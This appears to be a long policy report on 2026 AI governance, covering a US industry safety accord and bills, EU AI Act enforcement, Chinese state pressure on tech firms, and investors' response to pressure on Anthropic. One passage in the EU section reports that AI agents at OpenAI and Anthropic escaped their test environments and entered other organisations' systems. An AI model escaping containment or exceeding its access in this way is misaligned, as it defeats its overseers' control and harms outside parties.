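Early access has a clearer effect on competition among customers. A security company or bank on the list of trusted partners can find and fix flaws in its software before its competitors have the tool. There is good reason to give power grids and hospitals access first. But nobody outside the process can check whether officials choose partners by need or by familiarity, and companies that already work with the government are easier to vet.

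Audits favour large companies because much of the cost does not depend on a company's sales. A hypothetical audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05 percent of revenue from a developer with sales of $10 billion and 10 percent from one with sales of $50 million. The accord imposes this cost only on its six signatories, all of them large, so for now it is more a burden on incumbents than a barrier to their rivals. That would change if Congress required the same steps of every developer or if big customers began to demand audits before buying. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which smaller companies could later have to meet. A law could avoid much of the problem by applying only above a capability threshold, since a small company with an ordinary model does not need a frontier audit.

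No one has measured an effect on competition yet, because the framework is too new and too secret and the companies have not finished hiring their auditors.

### The bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would replace these arrangements with a statute. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

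Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least restrictive of the three proposals, and its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", directly criticizing the NSA's role under the June order. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

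None of the three proposals had become law by early December, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. The most obvious obstacle is the president, who has promised not to support new "guardrails" and could veto a bill. The SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer. State law is another likely obstacle, because many in the industry want a federal statute that overrides the states, whereas all three proposals would leave stricter state laws in place. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so a compromise will be difficult.

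The accord gives politicians a reason to wait. It states that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time, but not when. Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg led to the accord, has the most influence over which bills the House votes on.

### What would make the accord credible

A company with only financial motives keeps a costly promise when

c < p × L,

where c is the cost of keeping it, p is the chance that others discover a breach and L is what the company would then lose. Suppose that fixing a safety problem would delay a launch at a cost of $50 million, that outsiders have a 10 percent chance of learning that the company skipped the repair, and that discovery would cost it $200 million in lost business. The expected loss is $20 million, so the company launches. If auditors published their findings and raised the chance of discovery to 40 percent, the expected loss would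 be $80 million and the repair would pay for itself. These figures are invented, but they show why publication could do a lot even without fines.

The companies could set a deadline for completing audits and publish summaries, leaving out details that would help attackers. They could also agree on what auditors must be allowed to examine, including models they use internally, and bar auditors from selling them other services. Penalties would need a contract or a statute, because Trump cannot impose fines just by calling a promise morally binding.

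The government would have to make promises of its own. It could publish the review procedure, give reasons when it asks a developer to delay, and state what kind of finding would lead it to use export controls again. Otherwise a developer that reports a serious flaw may give officials grounds for another shutdown, so its safest course might be to hire a less thorough auditor.

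## European enforcement under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires several things that the White House accord leaves voluntary. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. A year later, the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), gained the power to enforce them. According to the Commission, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

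### Duties, powers and fines

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, explain each model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

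The category of general-purpose models with systemic risk covers the most advanced models, and its risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Under Article 55, providers of these models have four additional duties: they must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model and the infrastructure it runs on. They do not need the Commission's permission to launch.

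The AI Office normally starts by asking for information. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It must give its reasons and a deadline. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

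The Commission has to send a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when it received Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter in June.

The Act is clearer about the procedure for withdrawing or recalling a model than about what would justify it. Article 93 ties risk-reduction measures to an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it allows the Commission to request a withdrawal or recall whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer therefore can't know in advance which finding would lead the Commission to request its model's removal from the European market.

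Article 101 sets the maximum fine:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover.

For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or 3 percent. The two limits, 3 percent of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the cap is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could owe 15 percent of it. Fast growth reduces the share because the cap is based on the previous year's turnover. If the first company's turnover tripled to €60 billion in the year of the decision, the cap would still be €600 million, or 1 percent of its current turnover.

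Losing the EU market could cost more than the fine. If the €20 billion company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost it €600 million in sales after about eight weeks.

### The code of practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms, so the Commission had 13 independent experts write a code of practice that explains how to meet them. More than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties applied.

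Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary, but a signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must propose "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

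AI developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code of practice, so it is too strong to say the Commission forced them to sign. But the Commission wanted signatures, and it also judges the alternatives that non-signatories propose. A cautious company would see the advantage of signing without being threatened.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the list.

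Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The complaint about scope has some basis, because the code tells signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if the risks are acceptable, while the Act exempts much of the research before release. Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason to refuse, because Meta must now design its own way of complying without knowing whether the Commission will accept it.

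### The first investigations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In late August, the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A Commission spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*).

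OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report of 14 October, states that the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the Commission's questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A company that answers incorrectly or incompletely risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's safety rules.

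On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had not opened them by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

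### Whether the Act covers tests

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, because both happened during testing. The companies could rely on two exemptions in Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes. Paragraph 6 exempts models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.

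Paragraph 6 probably won't help the companies much. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis that Apollo Research published before the incidents, argues that the word "sole" rules out a model that also serves commercial ends. It compares the Act with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. By that standard, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as science, but improving a commercial model would not. It would also be hard to call a test controlled if the agent got out. However, the companies could point to EU data protection law, which defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development.

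Paragraph 8 is the better defence because it expressly mentions testing and does not require a scientific purpose. On Pistillo's reading, it stops applying once a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it. The Commission would therefore ask whether either company was already using or selling the model at the time of the test. Paragraph 8 also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but both companies meant their tests to stay isolated, and it would be odd to say that an escape turned them into real-world tests.

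The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". That word would add little if a provider could ignore everything that happened before release. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest if the company had already released the model, because it then clearly had duties under Article 55, and weaker if the model never reached the market.

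Regulators learned of these incidents from the developers, and the threat of an investigation could discourage such reports, as could the threat of another export order. The duty to report serious incidents limits this risk, but only if the Act covers the test.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academic researchers who publish models and code alongside their papers could become subject to rules designed for companies such as Google. The Act's partial exemption for openly licensed models would spare them some paperwork, but they would still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

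### Effects on releases, costs and investment

There is little evidence so far that the rules for general-purpose models have kept products out of Europe. In June 2026 Apple was withholding its new Siri AI from the EU, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, blamed Apple for the decision, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). But when Apple held back AI features in 2024, it cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so the Siri decision is weak evidence of the AI Act's effects. Anthropic offered Fable 5 in Europe at launch, and European customers lost access to it because of an American order.

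Estimates of compliance costs mostly concern the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, forecast that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose cost figures the forecast used, objected that those figures applied only to high-risk systems and to companies that had none of the required procedures in place. The forecast also predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it does not include the cost of those rules to developers such as OpenAI and Mistral.

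The best-known evidence on investment comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the US before and after that date. They estimated that, relative to the US, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent. These declines are effects of the law if the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel.

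These effects are large, but the study covers only the first few months, when some investors may have postponed deals they later made. The comparison also assumes that, without the GDPR, European investment would have followed the American trend. A US boom that year would make the European loss look bigger, and the GDPR also applied to American start-ups with European users.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the loss of about a third of the apps to GDPR and found that new app releases fell by half. Because the store is global, these results depend heavily on timing, and other changes to the store in the same period could explain part of them.

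Neither result carries over easily to frontier AI. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including very small ones, while the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to a handful of companies with billions to spend. The GDPR more closely resembles the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which reach many ordinary firms. Investors may also see regulation as an advantage for some firms, as the IMF paper on the AI Act's proposal suggested.

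### Postponement and credibility

Mistral and other European companies asked in 2025 for a two-year delay to the Act, but the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Negotiations on the change broke down in the spring, The EU AI Act Newsletter reported, and the European Parliament did not vote on it until its 15–18 June 2026 session, less than seven weeks before the rules were due to apply. The EU then postponed the rules to 2027 after pressure from large technology companies, according to China Daily (2026).

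There was a practical case for the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Even in September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found that official guidelines had not settled basic questions such as how to distinguish AI from ordinary software. But the delay rewarded companies that had not prepared and gave those that had prepared a reason to doubt the new date too.

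The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, which should make its commitments more credible to frontier developers. But it could not issue fines under the rules for these models during their first year. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers were slow to comply and that their disclosures remained vague.

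The AI Office also has limited staff for technical cases. Agence Europe reported, before the new powers took effect, that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Commission's case against Elon Musk's platform X under the Digital Services Act suggests how quickly it is likely to act. The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million two years later over misleading verification marks and advertising practices, according to Euronews (2026). The fine shows that the Commission will punish an American company despite objections from Washington. At the same speed, though, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would not come until about the end of 2028, long after both had replaced the models involved.

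A settlement could be much faster. Either company could offer to isolate its tests better and admit outside inspectors, and the Commission could make those promises binding. That would deal with the immediate danger, but the courts might never decide whether the Act covers testing, which would leave the next developer whose agent escapes with the same uncertainty.

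## Chinese state pressure on technology and AI companies

China has the longest record of how technology companies fare under state pressure. Between late 2020 and 2022, Beijing stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale, fined the country's biggest online retailer and ordered app stores to remove the country's main ride-hailing service. Economists have since measured some of the effects. The government now also presses AI developers, sometimes through published rules and sometimes through instructions known only from unnamed sources.

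### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Alibaba's Jack Ma, planned to sell about $35 billion of shares in November 2020. Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in late October, and they halted the sale two days before trading was due to start. Fortune (2020) reported that new curbs on financial firms had triggered the suspension and that draft antitrust rules for internet companies followed a week later. Chinese technology giants then lost $260 billion of market value in two days, according to McGregor (2020) in *Beijing’s new antitrust rules have cost Chinese tech giants $260 billion*.

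On 24 December 2020, China's competition regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba, which had allegedly made merchants choose between its platforms and its rivals', and made the products of those who refused harder to find. In April 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba 18.23 billion yuan ($2.78 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 domestic sales. European and American authorities also pursue exclusive dealing, but this case was part of a wider campaign against what President Xi Jinping called the "disorderly expansion" of private capital. Competition Policy International noted that China was also imposing new rules on financial services and private tutoring at the time.

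Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later, China's internet regulator announced a data-security review, and that weekend it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Investors who had just bought the shares had little warning. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022. In July of that year, a year after opening the review, the regulator fined the company about $1.2 billion and explained in detail for the first time what it had done wrong.

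Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* reports that an index of US-listed Chinese internet companies fell 52.2 percent between 17 February 2021 and 15 March 2022. The next day, a committee led by Vice Premier Liu He promised to finish the "rectification" of platform companies soon, and Hong Kong's main technology index rose about 22 percent. By October the Hong Kong index had dropped below its March low, although lockdowns and a property slump were also hurting the economy. In July 2023, regulators closed the Ant case with a fine of about $1 billion, and the leadership issued a 31-point plan to support private business. In February 2025, Xi met Ma and other founders, including Liang Wenfeng of the AI developer DeepSeek. A law promoting the private economy took effect that May.

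### Effects on share prices

*The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) uses an event study to measure how Alibaba's shares moved relative to the market. When the Chinese regulator announced its investigation, the shares fell by 8.6 to 18.2 percent in Hong Kong and 8.3 to 13.9 percent in New York. After it announced a record fine, they rose by as much as 7.3 percent in Hong Kong and 9.2 percent in New York. Khoo, Lai and Tian infer that investors had feared something worse, because Chinese antitrust law gave little guidance on how officials would set a penalty.

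The fine was 4.2 percent of the value Alibaba lost over the two announcements, which implies a net loss of about $66 billion. In the EU and the US, fines were 16 percent and 13 percent of the value lost. But some of Alibaba's loss probably came from other news. On the day the investigation opened, financial regulators also said they would summon Ant, in which Alibaba held a stake of about one-third.

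Khoo and colleagues built a "synthetic Alibaba" from similar firms and compared its profits with the real company's. They estimated that the case cost Alibaba 7 to 9 percent in gross profit margins. Part of that loss could be intended, since a company that can no longer force merchants into exclusive deals should earn less.

*Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin et al., 2025) compared Chinese and American internet platforms using daily share prices from 2010 to 2022. The start of a Chinese investigation lowered the target's market value and raised its competitors'. When the investigation ended, the target's shares recovered, but shares in other leading platforms accused of the same conduct fell, presumably because investors expected those platforms to be investigated next. European and American actions against US platforms had only minor effects.

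The researchers interpret the stronger reaction to Chinese antitrust legislation as a sign that investors believe Chinese officials have more discretion. Differences in speed may partly explain why markets responded differently to investigations. The Alibaba case took less than four months, while a European or American case can last for years, leaving investors little to factor into share prices on the first day.

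The effect on rivals is less certain than the effect on the target. Khoo and colleagues found mixed results for competitors when the Alibaba investigation opened. TIME's *China's Tech Crackdown Drives $200 Billion Selloff* (2020) described investors selling shares in other large technology firms because they feared scrutiny would spread.

### Effects on venture funding and new firms

Some investors expected the campaign to help start-ups. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *China Comes For Its Tech Giants* (2021), Zhou Xiang of China Renaissance said that venture capitalists had been dropping deals because a technology giant might enter the same market, and that antitrust rules would ease this worry.

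The best study of the first year under China's antitrust guidelines for platforms, which took effect in February 2021, covers 168 industries from February 2020 to January 2022. Rong, Sokol and colleagues summarise their research in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. One or more of six large platforms, such as Alibaba and Tencent, already had a strong presence in 41 of the industries before the guidelines took effect. Relative to the other 127, monthly investments in these 41 then fell by 22.66 percent and the entry of new firms by 17.37 percent. Early-stage funding fell most. The counts exclude the six platforms' own investments, which the guidelines were meant to restrain.

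Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unexposed industries from the change in the exposed ones. The averages in an earlier draft, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023), show more clearly where the result comes from.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
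| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New firms, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New firms, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

Investment in the industries exposed to the guidelines hardly changed, while investment in the other industries boomed. If investors moved money from online retail to factory software, for example, comparing the two groups counts that money twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, and overstates the harm to the country. The number of new firms fell in both groups, so most of that decline had causes other than the guidelines.

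The researchers tested whether the result was due to chance by picking 41 industries at random 500 times, which produced an average effect close to zero. That test cannot rule out the effects of other policies aimed at the same industries. The exposed group includes school tutoring and video games, which the government restricted separately in the summer of 2021. A single year is also too short to show whether weakening the largest companies eventually makes room for new ones.

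A more dramatic figure is much less reliable. Fortune (2024) cited data from the research company IT Juzi showing that the number of companies founded in China fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. IT Juzi's chief executive replied that the data did not cover all start-ups. For the two years that Rong and colleagues studied, IT Juzi listed 7,484 new companies, while another database listed 19,196.

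Venture funding in China fell sharply, but the crackdown was only one reason. The Diplomat (2024) reported that the number of early-stage companies receiving venture money dropped from 7,180 in 2018 to 2,780 in 2023, and attributed the drop to trade tensions and tighter global finance as well as the crackdown. In a survey cited by S&P Global, the share of institutional investors who ranked China among the most attractive Asian markets fell from 58 percent in 2021 to 3 percent in 2024. The investors gave political tension with the US, the Chinese economy and regulation by both governments as reasons. No study has cleanly separated these causes for the whole market.

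### Registration of public AI services

China's basic demands on AI developers are published in the Interim Measures for generative AI, which since 15 August 2023 have applied to any company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. The Measures exempt research and internal tools. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a government security assessment and register its algorithm.

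In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears contrasts China's release rules with the improvised American measures of June 2026. Chinese companies know what evidence they must submit and can plan for it. Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot 16 days after the Chinese rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by April 2025.

The comparison is fair on procedure, but the measures also impose political duties, including a duty to uphold "core socialist values". A developer cannot tell from the text which answer on a sensitive subject will satisfy an official. The number of registrations shows that companies can complete the process, but not how many gave up or how much their models had to refuse.

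### Limits on exporting models

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (July 2026) reported that the commerce ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the ministry nor the companies responded to it.

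The rules the government proposed on 16 October were milder. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it exempts foreign customers who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. An outright ban would cover narrower categories, such as the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

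Beijing's draft is more permissive on remote access than Washington's June order, which required a licence even for a foreigner to use Fable 5. The Chinese government also published its text and took comments until 15 November, but the draft's requirement that exporters register certain transfers applied from the day it appeared. Eight days later, ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

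### Pressure to use Chinese chips

China's pressure on companies to replace American chips is partly public. Its five-year plans call for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and in July 2025 its internet regulator publicly summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Instructions to particular AI developers are known only from press reports.

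The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, according to people familiar with the work. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. It missed its planned release in May. One of the newspaper's sources also blamed slow data labelling, so the chips may not explain the whole delay. If the report is right, this is an unusually direct example of state pressure slowing research at a frontier developer.

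In congressional testimony titled *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) cited estimates that domestic companies supplied nearly 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had supplied at least 90 percent before 2023. American export controls caused much of this shift by making the best Nvidia chips hard to buy. Both governments are therefore pushing Chinese developers toward domestic chips, and a developer that learns to work with Huawei's hardware now would be safer if Washington tightened the controls again.

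### Travel limits on researchers

A regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country who have broken technology-export rules in a way that may endanger "industrial security or technological security", in Sinocism's translation. Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, stress that the provision requires a violation and that officials may not bar people from leaving merely because of their job or employer.

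Leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced travel restrictions since early 2026, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. If the report is accurate, officials are restricting people because of what they know, whether or not they have broken a rule. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that only actual cases will show outsiders how officials use the new regulation.

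No one has measured the effect on research. Bloomberg's report suggested that ambitious specialists may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave, in which case the restrictions could drive away some of the people they are meant to keep.

### The reversal of Meta's Manus purchase

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, laying off staff in China during the move, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion and said the deal complied with the law.

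In April 2026, China's state planning agency, citing national security, ordered Meta to undo its completed purchase of Manus. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and told some users to back up their work before it deleted everything they had produced since the sale.

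Both companies complied with this formal order, so its effect is clearer than that of the chip or travel pressure. The government has a serious argument that a company should not be able to develop sensitive technology in China and then escape its export laws by moving abroad. But the general rules, new outbound investment regulations that Reed Smith (2026) describes as covering an investment from start to finish, took effect only on 1 July, more than two months after the order. A founder who had followed Manus to Singapore in 2025 could not have read them before moving. Reuters' sources also said that officials were investigating other AI start-ups that had moved abroad.

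### Whether investors still believe Beijing

One view is that investors learned from the crackdown to discount official promises. Share prices in 2022 fit this view fairly well, since they jumped when Liu He promised relief and then fell below their previous low. The Manus order also fits, since it came after three years of official support for private business.

The opposite view is that clear priorities and state money let AI companies recover. Venture and private equity investment in China fell 38.7 percent in the first half of 2024, yet KrASIA reported that Moonshot raised $1 billion that year and Zhipu (now Z.ai) raised $400 million. China has since set up a $138 billion national venture fund. Chinese open-weight models were gaining customers abroad well before the American export order of June 2026.

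Good models, however, are weak evidence that state support worked. DeepSeek's early money came from its founder's hedge fund, and Alibaba, the main target of the crackdown, led Moonshot's large funding round. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency largely to a shortage of chips and capital. Public money may also leave fewer companies competing. A study of Chinese cities published by ECGI, a corporate governance research network, found that after a city launched a government venture fund, early-stage investment rose but fewer new firms appeared.

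Investors seem to have concluded that they can count on Beijing to keep favouring AI, as it has done openly since its 2017 national plan, but not to leave a successful company alone or let its founders sell it. China's promises to support AI are therefore more credible than its promises not to interfere with companies, which suits developers who want to grow at home better than those who hope for a foreign buyer.

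### Lessons for the United States

The finding most likely to apply to American developers is that uncertainty can hurt a company more than the penalty itself. Alibaba's shares rose after a record fine, apparently because investors finally knew its size. An American developer whose export licence depends on unstated criteria faces the kind of uncertainty Alibaba faced before the fine. The harm to related firms could carry over as well, since start-ups that build on a targeted company's products must guess how far officials will go.

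Heather, of the US Chamber of Commerce, uses the start-up study to argue against European-style platform regulation in general. The study cannot support such a broad conclusion, because it measures the effects of rules introduced abruptly during a wider crackdown. Similar rules introduced slowly, with clear limits, might have different effects.

The biggest difference between Chinese and US government pressure on companies is the role of the courts. Alibaba accepted its fine without appealing, whereas Anthropic sued the US government and had an injunction 17 days later. A Chinese company that fought the state in public would risk much more than losing the case. The D.C. Circuit's deference to the Pentagon makes the difference smaller for military suppliers, but American officials still have to defend their reasons before judges they do not control.

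American developers can also replace nervous investors more easily. The four largest US cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Chinese internet companies had relied heavily on foreign shareholders, who left. The Chinese funding losses would therefore poorly predict what would happen in the United States.

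Party control gives the Chinese government powers that the US government lacks, such as barring a private company's researchers from leaving the country by administrative decision. It also lets the Chinese government pursue one industrial priority for decades, whereas American companies face the risk that a new president could revoke a predecessor's AI policy on the first day in office. American companies do, however, have better protection against hostile officials.

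The small market reaction to American antitrust cases may be falsely reassuring, because those cases move slowly and give companies years to respond. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic took effect the same evening, which is closer to how China's regulators treated Ant and Didi.

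## Investors' response to the pressure on Anthropic

Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until 19 November 2026, so for most of the year investors could respond to the government's pressure only through private funding rounds, remarks to reporters and quiet diplomacy. Anthropic's valuation kept rising, from $380 billion two weeks before the February ban to $1.5 trillion in its initial public offering.

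### Valuation and revenue from February to December

Anthropic's last valuation before the ban was $380 billion, set on 12 February when it raised $30 billion from investors including GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) put the company's run-rate revenue at $14 billion. A run rate scales up recent sales to a full year, so for a company growing as fast as Anthropic it is far higher than revenue over the past twelve months.

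Anthropic's revenue run rate had reached $47 billion by May, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). O'Brien (2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion when the company filed confidentially for an IPO on 1 June. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts the run rate above $65 billion for July. It adds that Anthropic may count the full price of some sales made through cloud companies, while its competitors count only their own share, which would make Anthropic look larger by comparison.

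| Date in 2026 | Event | Valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Funding round | $380bn | $14bn run rate |
| 27 February to 4 March | Ban and supply chain risk designation | | |
| 26 March | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the wider ban | | |
| May | | | $47bn run rate |
| 1 June | Confidential IPO filing | $965bn | |
| 12 June | Export order | | |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the order | | |
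| July | | | Over $65bn run rate |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic | | |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit upholds the Pentagon exclusion | | |
| July to September | Third quarter | | $17.0bn in the quarter |
| 18 November | IPO priced at $83 a share | $1.5tn | |
| 19 November | Shares close 17% above the IPO price | $1.75tn | |
| 4 December | Shares about 45% above the IPO price | About $2.2tn | |

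The third-quarter figure comes from an amended filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The IPO valuation comes from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The December valuation is the IPO valuation plus 45 percent.

Trading was volatile from the start. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They fell below $100 within minutes. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* reported a 17 percent gain at the close. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, wrote that the shares dropped below the IPO price within a week, but Fortune reported that they had more than recovered by 4 December.

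Dividing the valuation by annual revenue shows roughly what investors paid for each dollar of sales. The ratio was 27 in February, 21 on the May and June figures, and 22 at the IPO price, taking annual revenue as four times the third-quarter figure. Investors therefore paid less per dollar of sales after the designation than before it. This could be a discount for political risk, but investors also tend to pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger and they expect its growth to slow. By 4 December the ratio was about 32, and market swings that large would hide a modest political discount.

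### Investors' efforts to calm the dispute

Some of Anthropic's largest investors also did business with the Pentagon, which made defending the company awkward. Semafor's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that Amazon's Andy Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, although Anthropic was the biggest user of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Another investor told Semafor that speaking up might make the administration angrier.

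After the ban, investors privately tried to limit the damage. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 March that Jassy had met Amodei, and that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted other investors to look for a solution. Not all the investors were happy with Amodei's hard line.

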